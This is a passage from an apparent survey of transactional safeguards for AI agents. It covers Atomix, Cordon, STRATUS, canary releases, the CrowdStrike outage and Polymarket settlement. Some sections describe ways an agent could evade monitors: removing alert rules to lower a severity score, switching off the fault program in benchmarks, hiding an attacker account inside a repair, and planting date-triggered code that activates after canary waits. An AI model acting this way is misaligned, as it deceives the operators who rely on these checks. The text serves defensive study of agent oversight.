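Even a deletion that went through an adapter would probably have succeeded. The frontier check establishes that no earlier conflicting work is outstanding, and a single agent deleting a volume has none. Only the optional pre-commit check could have stopped the deletion. Mohammadi and colleagues tested Atomix on 22 transactions that were formally in order but wrong in content. It committed all 22 without a pre-commit check and none with a check designed to recognize them.

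The adapters' descriptions must also be correct. The researchers introduced errors on purpose, with 200 trials for each kind:

- Scopes that were too narrow caused 66 violations, because Atomix did not recognize that two calls touched the same resource.
- A wrong effect class let 17 irreversible effects through. The tests of the misclassified email tool described earlier produced a much higher rate.
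- A missing compensating action left 35 effects in place, though Atomix did raise an alert.
- Scopes that were too broad caused no violations, only less parallel work.

When in doubt, a developer should therefore describe a call as touching more than it does. Names often cause trouble because one file can have several paths. In a test with 28 pairs of calls that should have conflicted, comparing names as plain text missed 12 of the conflicts. Atomix first converts names to a standard form, and missed none. It also relies on the orchestrator to raise frontiers at the right time. When the researchers raised them too early, transactions committed out of order in all 200 trials.

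Tools come with little of the information developers need to write these descriptions. Many agents find their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard that lets a tool's provider attach a few hints, such as whether the tool is destructive. The standard has no hint for an idempotency key or a compensating action. In July 2026, Trofimov and Novikov collected the descriptions of 98,291 tools from servers in the official MCP registry. Only 12.9% had a usable statement about whether the tool was destructive, and 3.1% were declared destructive. The survey did not test how the tools behave, and some may be safer than their descriptions suggest, but an adapter's author has to check each tool to find out.

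### When the reply gets lost

If the connection breaks after an agent tries to book a flight, the airline may or may not have booked the seat. Trofimov and Novikov consider the agent's options. Trying again may book a second seat, and assuming success may leave the traveler without one. The agent may request a refund or cancellation for a booking that never existed, or give up without canceling and leave an unwanted booking. Waiting avoids these mistakes but leaves the task unfinished.

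They conclude that no software on the agent's side can solve this for every service. The service has to provide a reliable answer, for instance by letting the agent look up the status or by recognizing a repeated request and returning the original result. Atomix's idempotency keys help in the second case only if something on the receiving end uses them to detect repeats. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) takes the first approach, with a wrapper that checks the current state before retrying a call. This works only for services whose state the agent can read.

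A crash of Atomix itself raises a similar problem. Mohammadi and colleagues stopped the program at four points, 50 times each, and found no duplicate effects after the restart. In the 100 trials where the crash came before the effect ran, the effect was lost. These tests covered a single process on one machine. Running Atomix across several machines would require a shared store of frontiers and a replicated log, which they have only sketched.

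### Why two irreversible sends cannot be atomic

Suppose the trip also requires a non-refundable visa fee, and the agent must either pay the fee and send the confirmation email or do neither. Atomix holds both calls until the transaction is allowed to commit, then releases them one after the other. The payment goes through, but the mail server fails permanently. Atomix can't correctly treat the transaction as committed, because the email wasn't sent, or as aborted, because the fee has been paid and can't be refunded. If Atomix released the email first, the payment might fail instead, and the traveler would have a confirmation for a visa that nobody had paid for.

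Better software on the agent's side cannot close this gap. A log can record that a payment was sent, and retries help if the mail server recovers, but neither can take the payment back or force the server to accept a message. Mohammadi and colleagues state this limit for Atomix. Trofimov and Novikov argue that it applies to every system that sits above independent tools, though they have not yet written a formal proof. The missing piece is the prepare step of two-phase commit, which ordinary mail servers and most web services do not offer.

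Some services offer a hold that expires unless the customer confirms it. If all services but one offer holds, the agent can place the holds first, then make the one irreversible call, and confirm or release the holds depending on the result. This works if the result arrives before the holds expire. If two services offer no hold, one call can still take effect while the other fails. When that happens, Atomix retries a limited number of times, then stops and records which effects went out and which failed, so that a person can deal with the rest.

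### SagaLLM and the cost of compensating

SagaLLM, the saga system for language-model agents introduced earlier, carries out irreversible actions as it reaches them, whereas Atomix holds them back. Its travel example makes five bookings in sequence: a flight to Berlin, a hotel there, a train to Cologne, a second hotel and the return flight. A validation agent checks the inputs before each booking and the output afterwards, so if the output is wrong, the system has to cancel a booking it has already made. SagaLLM has no general way to hold an email until the last booking succeeds. Its validator does check the plan's content, such as whether the hotel nights cover the whole stay, which Atomix leaves to an optional check. Chang and Geng tested the system in March 2025 on four planning problems, including a family dinner and a wedding with delayed arrivals. The tests showed where language models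 lose track of constraints, but did not measure how many unwanted effects a failed task leaves behind.

Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, later tested SagaLLM against their own competing system. SagaLLM's published code would not run, so they repaired it, which may have affected the results. On customer-service tasks whose instructions mentioned the possible failures, SagaLLM succeeded in 97 to 100% of runs. It did much worse when the instructions did not mention the failures. In a scheduling task with a permanently broken machine, and with the usual limits removed, it went through ten rounds of replanning and about 34,000 unnecessary compensating actions before it gave up, using five million tokens (units of text a model processes). Perera and colleagues' system uses fixed rules and a log of completed calls to decide what to undo, and it handled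 that task in all three runs. But if it finds no compensating action for a tool, it treats the tool as having no side effects. It would therefore treat sending an email as harmless, whereas a correctly written Atomix adapter would hold the email.

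## Cordon: checking a whole task before its effects leave

In Atomix, checking a transaction's content is optional. Cordon, a research prototype from June 2026, is built around this check. It treats everything an agent does for one task as a single transaction and examines the whole transaction before any of its effects leave.

The main example in *Cordon* is an agent that has to diagnose an outage. The agent reads the application's logs, which contain an API key. It runs commands to summarize the failures, writes a note on how to fix them, and prepares a message for the on-call team's Slack channel. Each step is a normal part of the job, but if the key was copied from the logs into the message, posting the message would reveal the key to everyone in the channel.

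### Why checking each call is not enough

A check on the Slack call receives a channel name and some text, which may look the same whether or not the text reveals a secret. *Cordon* states this problem formally. Let π(H) be the part of a history H that a check receives. If π(H) = π(H′) for a harmful history H and a harmless history H′, the check cannot reliably distinguish them, however sophisticated it is. A filter on outgoing text can find a key copied word for word but may miss one that the agent has encoded. A monitor that reads the full record afterwards has the evidence, but by then the message has been sent.

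Other researchers have found the same problem. *Mind the GAP* (2026), which scores tool calls one at a time, describes a model that queries a patient list and a medication database separately. The rules allow each call, but the model can combine the results into restricted information. *StepGuard* (2026) tests a model that inspects each call before it runs, and 17.5% of the dangers that model missed were spread across several steps.

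### From the logs to the outbox

Cordon intercepts each call just before the tool runs. In the outage example, the task goes through five steps:

1. The agent reads the logs. Cordon lets the read go ahead and registers the result as an object that contains a secret.
2. The agent runs a command to summarize the failures. The command works on a copy of the project's files. Cordon adds a link from the logs to the summary in its lineage graph, a record of which results influenced which later results and effects.
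3. The agent writes the note. Cordon puts the file in shadow state, a provisional version of the workspace. The agent can read its own note there, but the real workspace stays unchanged.
4. The agent sends the Slack message. Cordon places it in an outbox, along with its destination and its lineage.
5. Cordon validates the transaction. It finds a path from the logs through the summary to the message, and checks whether the channel may receive the secret. Depending on the answer, it commits, asks a person for approval, or aborts.

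On an abort, Cordon discards the shadow files and cancels the message. Its outbox is meant to hold every outgoing action, including the agent's final answer to the user, whereas Atomix lets reversible calls run immediately. With Cordon, outsiders don't react to a reservation that later disappears, but messages are delayed, so the on-call team hears about the outage only when the agent has finished its task.

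Shell commands run in a sandbox that blocks network access by default, so the PocketOS agent's request to Railway would probably have failed. The outcome is less clear if the operator had put Railway on the list of allowed hosts. Commands reach those hosts through a proxy that records their traffic, but *Cordon* does not describe the proxy as holding requests until the commit.

### The commit condition

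Cordon judges a transaction T against the constraints that apply at time t:

C_t = (I_t, A_t, P_t)

Here I_t is the user's current intent, A_t is the authority the agent has been given, and P_t is the system's policy. The commit condition is:

commit(T) ⇒ valid(T, C_t) ∧ staged(E) ∧ recoverable(W, D)

In words, a transaction may commit only if it is valid under the current constraints, all its external effects E are still in the outbox, and Cordon can still undo its local writes W and deletions D. The time index matters because a user may withdraw a permission while the agent is working. The arrow points only one way, so meeting the condition does not guarantee that a transaction is harmless.

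*Cordon* defines "valid" with nine rules. One forbids any path in the lineage graph from a secret to an unauthorized destination. Another stops untrusted input from justifying a change to a sensitive file unless validation allows it. A third limits each human approval to one object, action, destination and period. *Janus* (Arslan, 2026) reports that, without such a limit, an earlier version of Arslan's own system counted a person's approval of 100 toward a different proposal for 1,000,000.

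The rules use the user's intent mainly to limit what the agent may do. None of them checks the quality of the finished work, so Cordon would release a message with the wrong diagnosis if it contained no secret and went to a permitted channel.

Rules about content can avoid blocking safe actions that a check on version numbers would block. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, changed records in a real database just before an agent's action took effect. Some changes made the action unsafe, while others, such as an updated audit field, did not matter. A check on version numbers blocked the action after 80% of the harmless changes. A check on the safety conditions themselves blocked it after none of them, and let no unsafe write through when the conditions covered the danger. But it missed all five of the further hazards that the conditions did not cover. Cordon's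 rules could be incomplete in the same way.

After validation, Cordon writes a manifest of what it is about to commit, then updates the local files and releases the messages separately. If it then crashes, it can use the manifest to finish or undo the file changes. It does not resend a message that may already have gone out unless it has evidence that the first attempt failed. The published tests cover little of this. Arslan notes that they only roll back a task and then check that it can resume. Arslan also finds no mention of a signed log that an outsider could verify.

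### Forty-five risky tasks

Cordon's developers tested it on 45 workflows, which they built by combining five kinds of risk with nine categories of existing defense. Without protection, the agent, which ran on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, committed a violation in every workflow. Cordon stopped all 45 violations, while adapters modeled on the existing defenses stopped 14, missed 26, and detected five only after the commit.

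The comparison favors Cordon because the same team built the system, the workflows and the imitations of rival defenses. More importantly, every workflow in the set is risky, so a program that blocked everything would also have scored 45 out of 45. The developers also ran Cordon on parts of two standard benchmarks with harmless tasks, where success went from 87.5% to 90.0% on tau-bench and stayed at 100% on Terminal-Bench. The agent can evidently still finish ordinary work, but the results do not show how often Cordon interrupted it for approval. False alarms are a concern for checks of this kind. Zheng and colleagues cite a study in which general monitoring rules flagged about 70% of attacks, but also 29.3% of harmless runs.

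The total also combines two different abilities, tracing where a piece of text came from and observing a command's effects, and the second is more dependable. Only 18 of the 45 workflows involve a secret leaving the system. The other 27 involve changes to sensitive files or mass deletions, where Cordon can run the command on a copy and check what changed. In one, a routine-looking helper command adds a line to the remote login settings. In another, a cleanup command stays inside its permitted folder but deletes more files than policy allows.

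The reported savings need similar care. The developers state that Cordon cut mean task time by 24.6–27.9%, but this leaves out the time spent waiting for approval. With the wait included, Cordon saved time only when the test rejected every risky action:

| Approval policy | Mean time per task | Change | Tokens, all tasks | Approval events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Cordon | 25.55 s | – | 1.89 million | 0 |
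| Reject risky actions | 23.64 s | −7.5% | 1.42 million | 36 |
| Mixed | 31.12 s | +21.8% | 1.45 million | 40 |
| Approve all | 31.35 s | +22.7% | 1.36 million | 45 |

The developers attribute the savings to Cordon cutting short risky runs, which would be rare in ordinary work. Cordon's own processing took 22–23% of the running time, again excluding the wait. If that share held for harmless tasks, they would take roughly 30% longer than without Cordon. The figures also imply that each approval in the approve-all runs took 12 or 13 seconds, though a person in a meeting would take much longer.

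Cordon's rollback took a median of 4.17 milliseconds over 15 trials, compared with 11 to 22 milliseconds for restoring the files with Git. The simpler Git commands left a median of 73 differences in the files, and none of the tasks could resume. A more thorough Git cleanup let 12 of the 15 tasks resume, while Cordon let all 15 resume. But Cordon took longer over the whole sequence of failed step, rollback and resumption, at 179 milliseconds against 100 to 111 for Git, because it does more bookkeeping before a step fails.

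### Tracing a sentence to its source

The check catches the secret in the outage example only if the graph links the logs to the summary. Software can observe such a link when a command reads one file and writes another, but nothing records which lines the model used when it reads the logs and writes a message in its own words. *Cordon* requires the graph to follow every transformation that preserves a dependence on the source, but does not explain how the software recognizes such a transformation in text the model has written. Its evaluation does not count missing or incorrect links.

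One solution is to assume that everything the model has read influences everything it writes afterwards. This misses no influence, but once the agent had read the logs, it could not even post "the outage is over". *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) notes that labels can get lost when a model paraphrases, but that distrusting all derived text would prevent much of the agent's useful work.

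*APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) keeps the cautious assumption and gives the agent ways to continue after a block. The agent can request approval for that exact call, or have a trusted program remove the sensitive parts. It can also start a disposable branch of itself that reads the data and returns only a value from a fixed list. In the outage example, the branch might read the logs and return "database" or "network". A manipulated branch could still pick the wrong word, but it could not pass on the key. In 1,320 protected test runs, no attack succeeded, and the agent kept 64% to 91% utility, a measure of how much useful work it completed.

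NeuroTaint, which Cai, Wen and Tang (2026) present in *Ghost in the Agent*, instead infers the links by comparing an outgoing call with the sources the agent read earlier. It looks for planted markers, shared wording and similar meaning. If it finds none of these, it asks a language model whether the agent would have made the same call without the source. In 400 scenarios, half of which contained a real flow of information, NeuroTaint missed 13 flows and raised 16 false alarms. A simpler system, which mainly checked whether a path led from an untrusted source to a sensitive tool, missed 92 and raised 106 false alarms. Most of NeuroTaint's misses involved text that the agent had reworded repeatedly.

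NeuroTaint analyzes finished runs, so by itself it can't stop a message from being sent. With Cordon, such a check could run while the message waits in the outbox, adding only about a quarter of a second per run. But NeuroTaint missed 13 of 200 flows, which is a lot when the effect is irreversible. Even a perfect graph would only show what a result depended on, which, as *When AI Agents Commit* (2026) argues, does not establish that the result is still valid.

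*Cordon* reports no test against an adaptive attacker, one who changes the attack in response to the defense. Such tests have lowered the scores of many defenses against prompt injection. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), defenses that did well on fixed attacks let through up to 50% of adaptive ones, and *MetaPI* (2026) found no defense that remained both secure and useful. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) reported somewhat better results for designs that restrict what an agent can do, as Cordon does. Cordon's outbox and shadow state do not depend on how a text is worded, so they should resist adaptive attacks better than the inferred links. Harm divided among separate tasks is another gap, because each task starts a new transaction.

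### Two related designs

Sun and colleagues, writing in August 2026, redefine all four ACID properties for agents. Atomicity means that effects become visible only if every required step and final check succeeds, with compensation where rollback is impossible. Consistency means that the outcome meets the task's conditions and is supported by evidence. Isolation extends to prompts and memory, so that a failed attempt does not influence the next one, and durability requires the evidence to outlast the model's conversation. Their data-analysis agent works in short cycles and commits each one separately. A small language model estimates how probable the agent's code is with and without the evidence collected so far. If the evidence makes little difference, the code probably isn't based on it, and the agent tries again. On KramaBench, a set of 104 data-analysis tasks, the system scored 74.6%,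 against 64.0% for Claude Code with the same underlying model. With a stronger model the lead shrank to 77.4% against 74.2%, at five times the cost. Keeping failed attempts in memory lowered the score in one subject area from 90.0% to 78.3%, which supports the new definition of isolation. These experiments measure only whether answers are correct, and code that is well supported by evidence can still send a secret to the wrong person.

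Sentinel, described in *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, April 2026), gets the missing facts from outside the task. It uses a graph of a company's contacts, documents and projects, including who may see what. Before an action runs, Sentinel copies the graph, applies the action to the copy and checks seven invariants, rules that must still hold afterwards. Suppose an agent reads a partner brochure and an internal quarterly report, then tries to email a combined summary to the partner. Sentinel makes the same cautious assumption about lineage and links every document read in the session to the recipient, so the link from the internal report breaks a rule. This assumption caused few problems in the test, where Sentinel classified 93.0% of 599 recorded runs correctly, with five false alarms and 37 missed violations. In a long session with dozens of documents, however,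 it could block almost any outgoing email. The test also assumed honest users and a complete graph. In a separate experiment, removing a random 10% of the graph's entries reduced the share of violations detected from 100% to 86.8% on average, and removing half reduced it to 51.6%.

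## Staged releases and repair agents that undo their own changes

Cordon checks what a change contains, but some faults appear only once a change runs on real machines. Operations teams deal with these faults by releasing software in stages and watching the machines that already have it:

1. Engineers run the new version in a test environment, a copy of the live system without customers.
2. They install it on a canary, a small share of the live machines.
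3. If the canary stays healthy for a set time, they widen the release in steps, perhaps to 10% of the machines and then to half, and wait again after each step.
4. If a health signal, such as the rate of crashes or failed requests, crosses a limit, software automatically reinstalls the old version.

The release is provisional for the company as a whole, but not for the customers on the canary. If the new version charges them twice, reinstalling the old version does not refund them.

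### What a canary can detect

Suppose a company has 100,000 machines, and a fault in the new version crashes each machine with probability p per day. With n machines in the canary and a wait of t days, the chance of seeing at least one crash is

1 − (1 − p)^(nt)

and the fault can reach at most n machines in the meantime. If it crashes every machine at once, a canary of 1,000 machines is certain to reveal it and spares the other 99,000. Rarer faults are harder to catch:

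| Crash probability per machine per day | 1,000 machines, 1 day | 1,000 machines, 7 days | 10,000 machines, 1 day | Crashes per day after full release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 50% | 63% | 10 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 7% | 10% | 1 |

For a given fault, the chance of seeing a crash depends only on nt, the number of machines in the canary multiplied by the number of days it runs. The company can raise that chance by enlarging the canary, which exposes more customers, or by waiting longer, which delays the release. For a 95% chance of seeing a crash, nt has to be about 3/p, where p is the probability that the fault crashes a given machine on a given day. If p is 1 in 10,000, a canary of 1,000 machines has to run for 30 days.

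This assumes that a single crash is enough to raise suspicion. If 1 in 100 machines crashes each day for unrelated reasons, a canary of 1,000 has about ten crashes a day, and nobody will notice an eleventh. Suppose the company halts a release only when crashes exceed the usual number by three standard deviations. If a fault crashes an additional 1 in 1,000 machines a day, the expected excess reaches that limit after about 90,000 machine-days, or 90 days on the same canary. The chance of an alarm at that point is still only about half.

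### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs on its customers' computers, and it sent out two kinds of updates. New versions of the software went first to CrowdStrike's own machines, then to early adopters, then to everyone else, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Content updates, which are data files describing suspicious behavior, skipped these stages so that CrowdStrike could respond quickly to new attacks.

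At 04:09 UTC on July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike released a content update that crashed Windows, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). It withdrew the update 78 minutes later. Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update* reports that more than eight million devices had crashed by then.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) attributes the crash to a mismatch between the file format, which had 21 fields, and the program, which supplied only 20 values to compare with them. Earlier files had a wildcard, which matches anything, in the last field, so the program never tried to read the missing value. One of the new entries required a specific match in that field, so the program tried to read a 21st value, went past the end of its list and crashed the operating system.

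CrowdStrike had a verifier, but it relied on the same wrong definition, so it too expected 21 values. The company had run a stress test in March, again with a wildcard in the last field, and four earlier releases of this kind had worked. A canary release would have tested the file against the actual program. If it had gone to 1% of the affected machines, about 80,000 would have crashed, and CrowdStrike would probably have noticed within minutes.

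Withdrawing the file protected computers that had not yet received it, but many that had received it crashed again before they could download the correction, because CrowdStrike's driver loads early in startup. Technicians had to start these machines in safe mode and delete the file by hand, sometimes after finding the recovery key for an encrypted disk. It took until July 29 for about 99% of the Windows installations to be online again. The remote rollback depended on the machines that the update had disabled, so even the canary machines would have needed manual repair.

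CrowdStrike now tests every new content file, and its program checks the length of the list before reading from it. Content updates go first to a canary, then to larger and larger groups. CrowdStrike waits after each step and rolls the update back if problems appear. Customers can also choose when and where to install updates.

### STRATUS and its commit rule

An agent that repairs live systems makes many small changes, often during an outage, when there is no time for a week-long canary. STRATUS, which Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) built for cloud services, rolls back any attempted repair that worsens a health signal. It uses one agent to detect failures, a second to diagnose them, a third to carry out repairs and a fourth to undo them. The detection and diagnosis agents have read-only access.

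Chen and colleagues call their rule transactional no-regression. It measures the severity μ of the system's state s by counting problems:

μ(s) = w₁|A| + w₂|V| + w₃|L|

A is the set of active alerts, V is the set of broken service promises, such as a missed response-time guarantee, and L is the set of unhealthy machines. The positive weights w set how much each kind of problem counts. If the whole system is down, severity is infinite.

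STRATUS treats each repair as a transaction of at most 20 commands. It records the state before the first command, runs the commands and measures severity again. If severity is the same or lower, the repair commits. Otherwise the undo agent restores the recorded state.

In one of the paper's examples, the agent moves programs off a failing machine. Severity rises from 12 to 18 during the move and then falls to 9, so the repair commits. A check after every command would have stopped the repair at 18. In another example, the agent installs a faulty version of a program, severity rises from 15 to 30, and STRATUS returns the system to a severity of 15.

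The guarantee follows by induction because a committed repair cannot raise severity and an aborted one restores the earlier level. Severity between repairs therefore never exceeds its level when the failure was detected. The intermediate values are hidden only from the other agents, so customers of a live service would still have experienced the severity of 30.

The proof also assumes that only one agent changes the system at a time and that undo restores the earlier state exactly. STRATUS enforces the first assumption with a lock, but the lock doesn't stop customers, engineers or failing hardware from changing the system during a repair. The second assumption is hardest to meet after a total crash. The rule still requires an undo, but there may be no running system to receive the undo agent's commands, just as CrowdStrike's correction couldn't reach machines that had already crashed.

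### Changes with no undo

For each change, STRATUS records the affected object's earlier state on a stack. The undo agent restores these states in reverse order, as in a saga.

This works fairly well on Kubernetes, a widely used platform for running programs on many machines. An operator describes the desired state, for example three copies of a program, and Kubernetes keeps adjusting the system to match. Undoing a change mostly means restoring the old description. But the description does not cover everything, so if a faulty version has written wrong prices into a database, restoring the old version leaves them wrong. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that application data and interactions with outside systems remain difficult.

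STRATUS rejects an action that has no undo, or replaces it with one that does. For example, it moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. It blocks the deletion of a namespace, which would remove a whole group of programs and settings at once. The repair agent also can't chain shell commands, because software can check a single command much more easily than an arbitrary script. Chen and colleagues concede that these hand-written rules may miss some destructive commands.

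Rejecting such actions can also interfere with legitimate work. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested a stricter version of the idea on customer-service tasks. Its system looks for a sequence of steps that would reverse a call, scores the sequence from 0 to 1 by its weakest step, and blocks the call if the score is below 0.8. Across six models and three kinds of tasks, this raised the average task score in only 8 of 18 combinations. On airline tasks, a small Llama model improved from 0.29 to 0.47, but the strongest model fell from 0.66 to 0.54. The strongest model also fell from 0.38 to 0.17 on retail tasks. These scores measure completed tasks, so they do not show how much harm the blocking prevented.

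### Benchmark results

Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS on AIOpsLab and ITBench, two benchmarks in which an agent has to repair a running system after researchers introduce a fault. All agents in the table used GPT-4o.

| Agent | AIOpsLab, 13 problems | ITBench, 18 problems |
|---|---|---|
| STRATUS | 69.2% | 50.0% |
| STRATUS, retries without undo | 23.1% | 50.0% |
| STRATUS, one attempt only | 15.4% | 11.1% |
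| Benchmark's own agent | 46.2% | 9.2% |
| Flash | 38.5% | Not tested |
| ReAct | 23.1% | Not tested |

On AIOpsLab, STRATUS solved nine problems and the benchmark's own agent solved six. That lead is uncertain because STRATUS's success rate ranged from 33% to 56% at other values of the model's temperature, a setting that controls randomness. The effect of undo is clearer. Without it, STRATUS solved only three problems, apparently because failed repairs left the system in a state where later attempts rarely worked. The retries took time, though, and STRATUS averaged 812 seconds and 88 cents per problem, compared with 223 seconds and 21 cents for the benchmark's agent.

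Undo made no difference on ITBench. In eight of the problems, STRATUS restarted the failing programs one by one. This cleared the alerts, which the benchmark counted as a successful repair, because the faults in the benchmark did not return after a restart. A real misconfiguration or defective disk would remain after a restart.

A newer benchmark by an overlapping team makes this shortcut harder. Clark, Su and colleagues (2026), in *SREGym*, gave agents 90 problems and checked the state of the running system as well as its responses to users. They also repeated the test with noise, meaning brief unrelated disturbances such as a restarting program or a slow network. STRATUS and Claude Code both used Claude Sonnet 4.6, and OpenAI's coding agent Codex used GPT-5.4:

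| Agent | Repaired, no noise | Repaired, with noise |
|---|---|---|
| STRATUS | 78.5% | 61.1% |
| Claude Code | 75.6% | 76.3% |
| Codex | 63.7% | 61.9% |

Clark and colleagues credit undo and retry for STRATUS's top score in tests without noise. But Claude Code, which lacks the STRATUS commit rule, came within three percentage points using the same model, so undo may matter less for success when the model is stronger. Noise affected STRATUS much more than Claude Code. The researchers observed that all the agents tended to pursue the first abnormality they found, even if it was only noise. The commit rule may add to the problem, since a disturbance that starts during a good repair can raise severity and cause STRATUS to undo the repair. The experiment did not separate these explanations.

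The main argument for the rule is that it limits damage, but neither study reports how often a failed repair left the system worse off. Both report successful repairs, time and cost. Evidence from live services is also scarce. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a survey published in November, found only one study of agent applications in production.

### Harmful changes that look healthy

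A severity score counts only the failures that someone chose to monitor. Suppose a repair agent restarts a crashed payment service and also creates an administrator account for an attacker. The restart clears two alerts and the new account triggers none, so severity falls and the system commits both changes. The agent could also create the account without restarting the service, because the system commits changes that leave severity the same.

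The agent could also lower severity by removing the alert rules. The monitoring system therefore belongs in the trusted core, out of the agent's reach. Clark and colleagues found a similar weakness in AIOpsLab and ITBench, where an agent could find and switch off the program causing the fault. They hid the equivalent program in their own benchmark.

Checking more signals helps catch ordinary faults. In one AIOpsLab problem, a service was running the wrong program file. Kubernetes reported every copy as healthy, but 115 of 117 simulated customer requests failed, so STRATUS kept working and eventually found the cause. If the wrong file had answered every request correctly and also sent a copy of the customer data elsewhere, both signals would have looked normal.

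An agent can also repair a system without correctly diagnosing the fault. In the noise-free SREGym test, STRATUS repaired the system about 62% of the time when its diagnosis was wrong. Such repairs are useful during an outage, but they leave engineers with committed changes that nobody properly understands.

If a fault cannot occur during the waiting period, p is zero for that period, and a canary of any size will miss it. *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* (Woodruff, 2026) describes an accidental case. In July 2026, Microsoft installed a fix on the servers that handle incoming traffic for Microsoft 365. The fix contained a bug that made the servers lock up under a certain kind of load. It ran worldwide for more than three months before that load occurred in November, and Outlook was down for most of a day. Microsoft said that AI agents had nothing to do with the outage.

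Chance traffic conditions triggered that bug, but an agent that wanted to cause harm could choose the trigger. It might write code that activates on a date after the last waiting period, or only for one customer outside the canary. Rolling back after the damage appears is also harder, because by then other changes may depend on the faulty version.

Keeping some machines on an older version, as CrowdStrike's customers could do with the main program, limits the damage only if that version predates the harmful change. Those machines also lack recent security fixes. The other option is to inspect the change for things like new accounts, disabled logs or code that depends on the date, but this has the same problems as Cordon's content checks.

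### AI-assisted changes and outages in 2026

Outages at Amazon show how hard it is to establish what AI contributed. In early March 2026, more than 22,000 users reported problems with Amazon's shopping site, and the company attributed the problems to a software deployment. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that an internal Amazon document listed AI-assisted changes as one factor in a series of incidents with a "high blast radius", meaning that they affected a large part of the system. According to the newspaper, someone deleted the reference to AI before staff met to discuss the incidents (Fortune, 2026).

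Amazon disputes much of this. It says that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and that only one involved an AI tool, when an engineer followed wrong advice the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. It also says its systems let the error have a broader impact than it should have. If so, smaller stages would have limited the damage whether the mistake came from the engineer or the tool.

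Amazon also denied that it had introduced new approval rules for engineers who use AI. But NDTV, citing a Business Insider report based on internal documents, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 critical systems that requires engineers to get two reviews before deploying. Both statements can be true if the rule applies to all code, not just code written with AI. Reviews may catch a mistake before release, but they do not limit how many machines a missed mistake reaches.

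Judging by broader figures, testing alone seems to let many faults through. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes a report in which four in five organizations had had outages because of AI code. Clark and colleagues cite a survey that found 43% of AI-generated changes needed debugging in production. Neither figure shows whether AI-written changes fail more often than human ones under the same release process. A company that ships twice as many changes will probably have more outages even if each change is as safe as before.

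AI also puts pressure on companies to shorten the waiting periods. After several large outages in November 2026, *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) reported that technical teams were hurrying to fix security flaws that AI had found, and that some of the patches had caused failures. Companies have a reason to skip the wait, because each day a patch spends on a canary leaves the other machines open to attack. Even an hour on a few thousand machines would have exposed the CrowdStrike fault, and an hour is a small delay for most patches. To catch the Microsoft bug, the company would have had to wait more than three months or reproduce the right load in a test.

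## Polymarket: trades matched off the blockchain and settled on it

On Polymarket, an exchange where people bet on future events, the wait between matching a trade off the blockchain and settling it on the blockchain gave traders time to back out of bets they had already lost. This wait was much shorter than the one in a staged release, which gives engineers time to notice a fault.

Traders on Polymarket buy and sell shares in an outcome. A "Yes" share pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 60 cents implies a chance of roughly 60%. The shares and the digital dollars used to buy them are entries on Polygon, a public blockchain that adds a block of transactions about every two seconds. A conventional exchange holds its customers' money and records trades in its own ledger. This is faster and cheaper than recording trades on a blockchain, but customers have to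 trust the exchange not to lose or steal their money.

Polymarket combines the two in a hybrid exchange. It matches trades on its own servers and settles them on the blockchain, while the money stays in the trader's own wallet until settlement. Polymarket describes the life of a trade in roughly these steps:

1. The trader signs an order that states which share to buy or sell, at what price and in what quantity.
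2. The operator, meaning Polymarket's servers, checks the signature and the trader's balance. It also checks the allowance, a standing permission for the exchange to move money out of the wallet.
3. The matching engine pairs the order with an opposite one. If there is none, the order waits in the order book, the list of open offers.
4. The operator sends the matched orders to a smart contract, a program stored on the blockchain. The contract checks them again and exchanges the money for the shares. Either the whole trade goes through or none of it does.
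5. Once the blockchain's rules no longer allow a reversal, the trade is final.

Steps 1 to 3 belong to the provisional layer, and the contract is the verifier for the commitment layer. Both traders learn of the match at step 3, before the contract has checked anything. *The Ghosts of Polymarket* (Shen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 1.75 million settlement transactions a day.

### What the operator can and cannot do

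The signature covers the share, the direction, the price and the amount. The contract rejects any order that doesn't match its signature, so the operator cannot forge an order or worsen its price. The operator also cannot empty a wallet, because the contract moves money only to carry out an order the owner has signed. The operator sets the trading fee, but the contract caps it.

The signature does not determine whether or when the operator handles an order. In 2017, Hacking Distributed's *The Cost of Decentralization in 0x and EtherDelta* examined two early exchanges where a server published signed orders and traders sent the matching pairs to the blockchain themselves. The server received every order first, so its operator could suppress an order or trade ahead of it, and outsiders would have found either very hard to detect.

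*ClockWork*, by Cline, Dryja and Narula, gives an example of trading ahead. One user offers to sell a coin for at least $9 and another offers to buy it for up to $10, so a fair exchange might match them at $9.50. A dishonest operator could instead drop the buyer's order, buy the coin for $9.01 under a false name, and offer it to the buyer for $9.99 in the next round. The operator would keep 98 cents. A settlement contract would accept the trades, because every signature would be valid and every price would be within the users' signed limits.

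In *TEX*, Khalil, Gervais and Felley (2019) propose a matching system that enforces the order sequence traders provide. Traders' assets stay safe even if the operator colludes with everyone else, though the operator can still take the exchange offline. According to Cline and colleagues, the system only partially protects against trading ahead, because users have to hide each real order among empty ones that can never match. To reduce the operator's chance of picking the real order to 1%, a user has to send 100 orders, 99 of them empty. ClockWork instead encrypts orders so that the exchange has to commit to a batch before anyone can read it, but this gives up continuous trading.

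Hacking Distributed also described how a trader could post an order and then move the promised tokens elsewhere. The trade would fail on the blockchain, and whoever had accepted the order would have paid a transaction fee for nothing. Checking the trader's balance first did not fully solve this, since the balance could change immediately after the check. The article warned that such attacks might not appear until these exchanges had substantial volume, which could create a false sense of security.

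### Five minutes of Bitcoin

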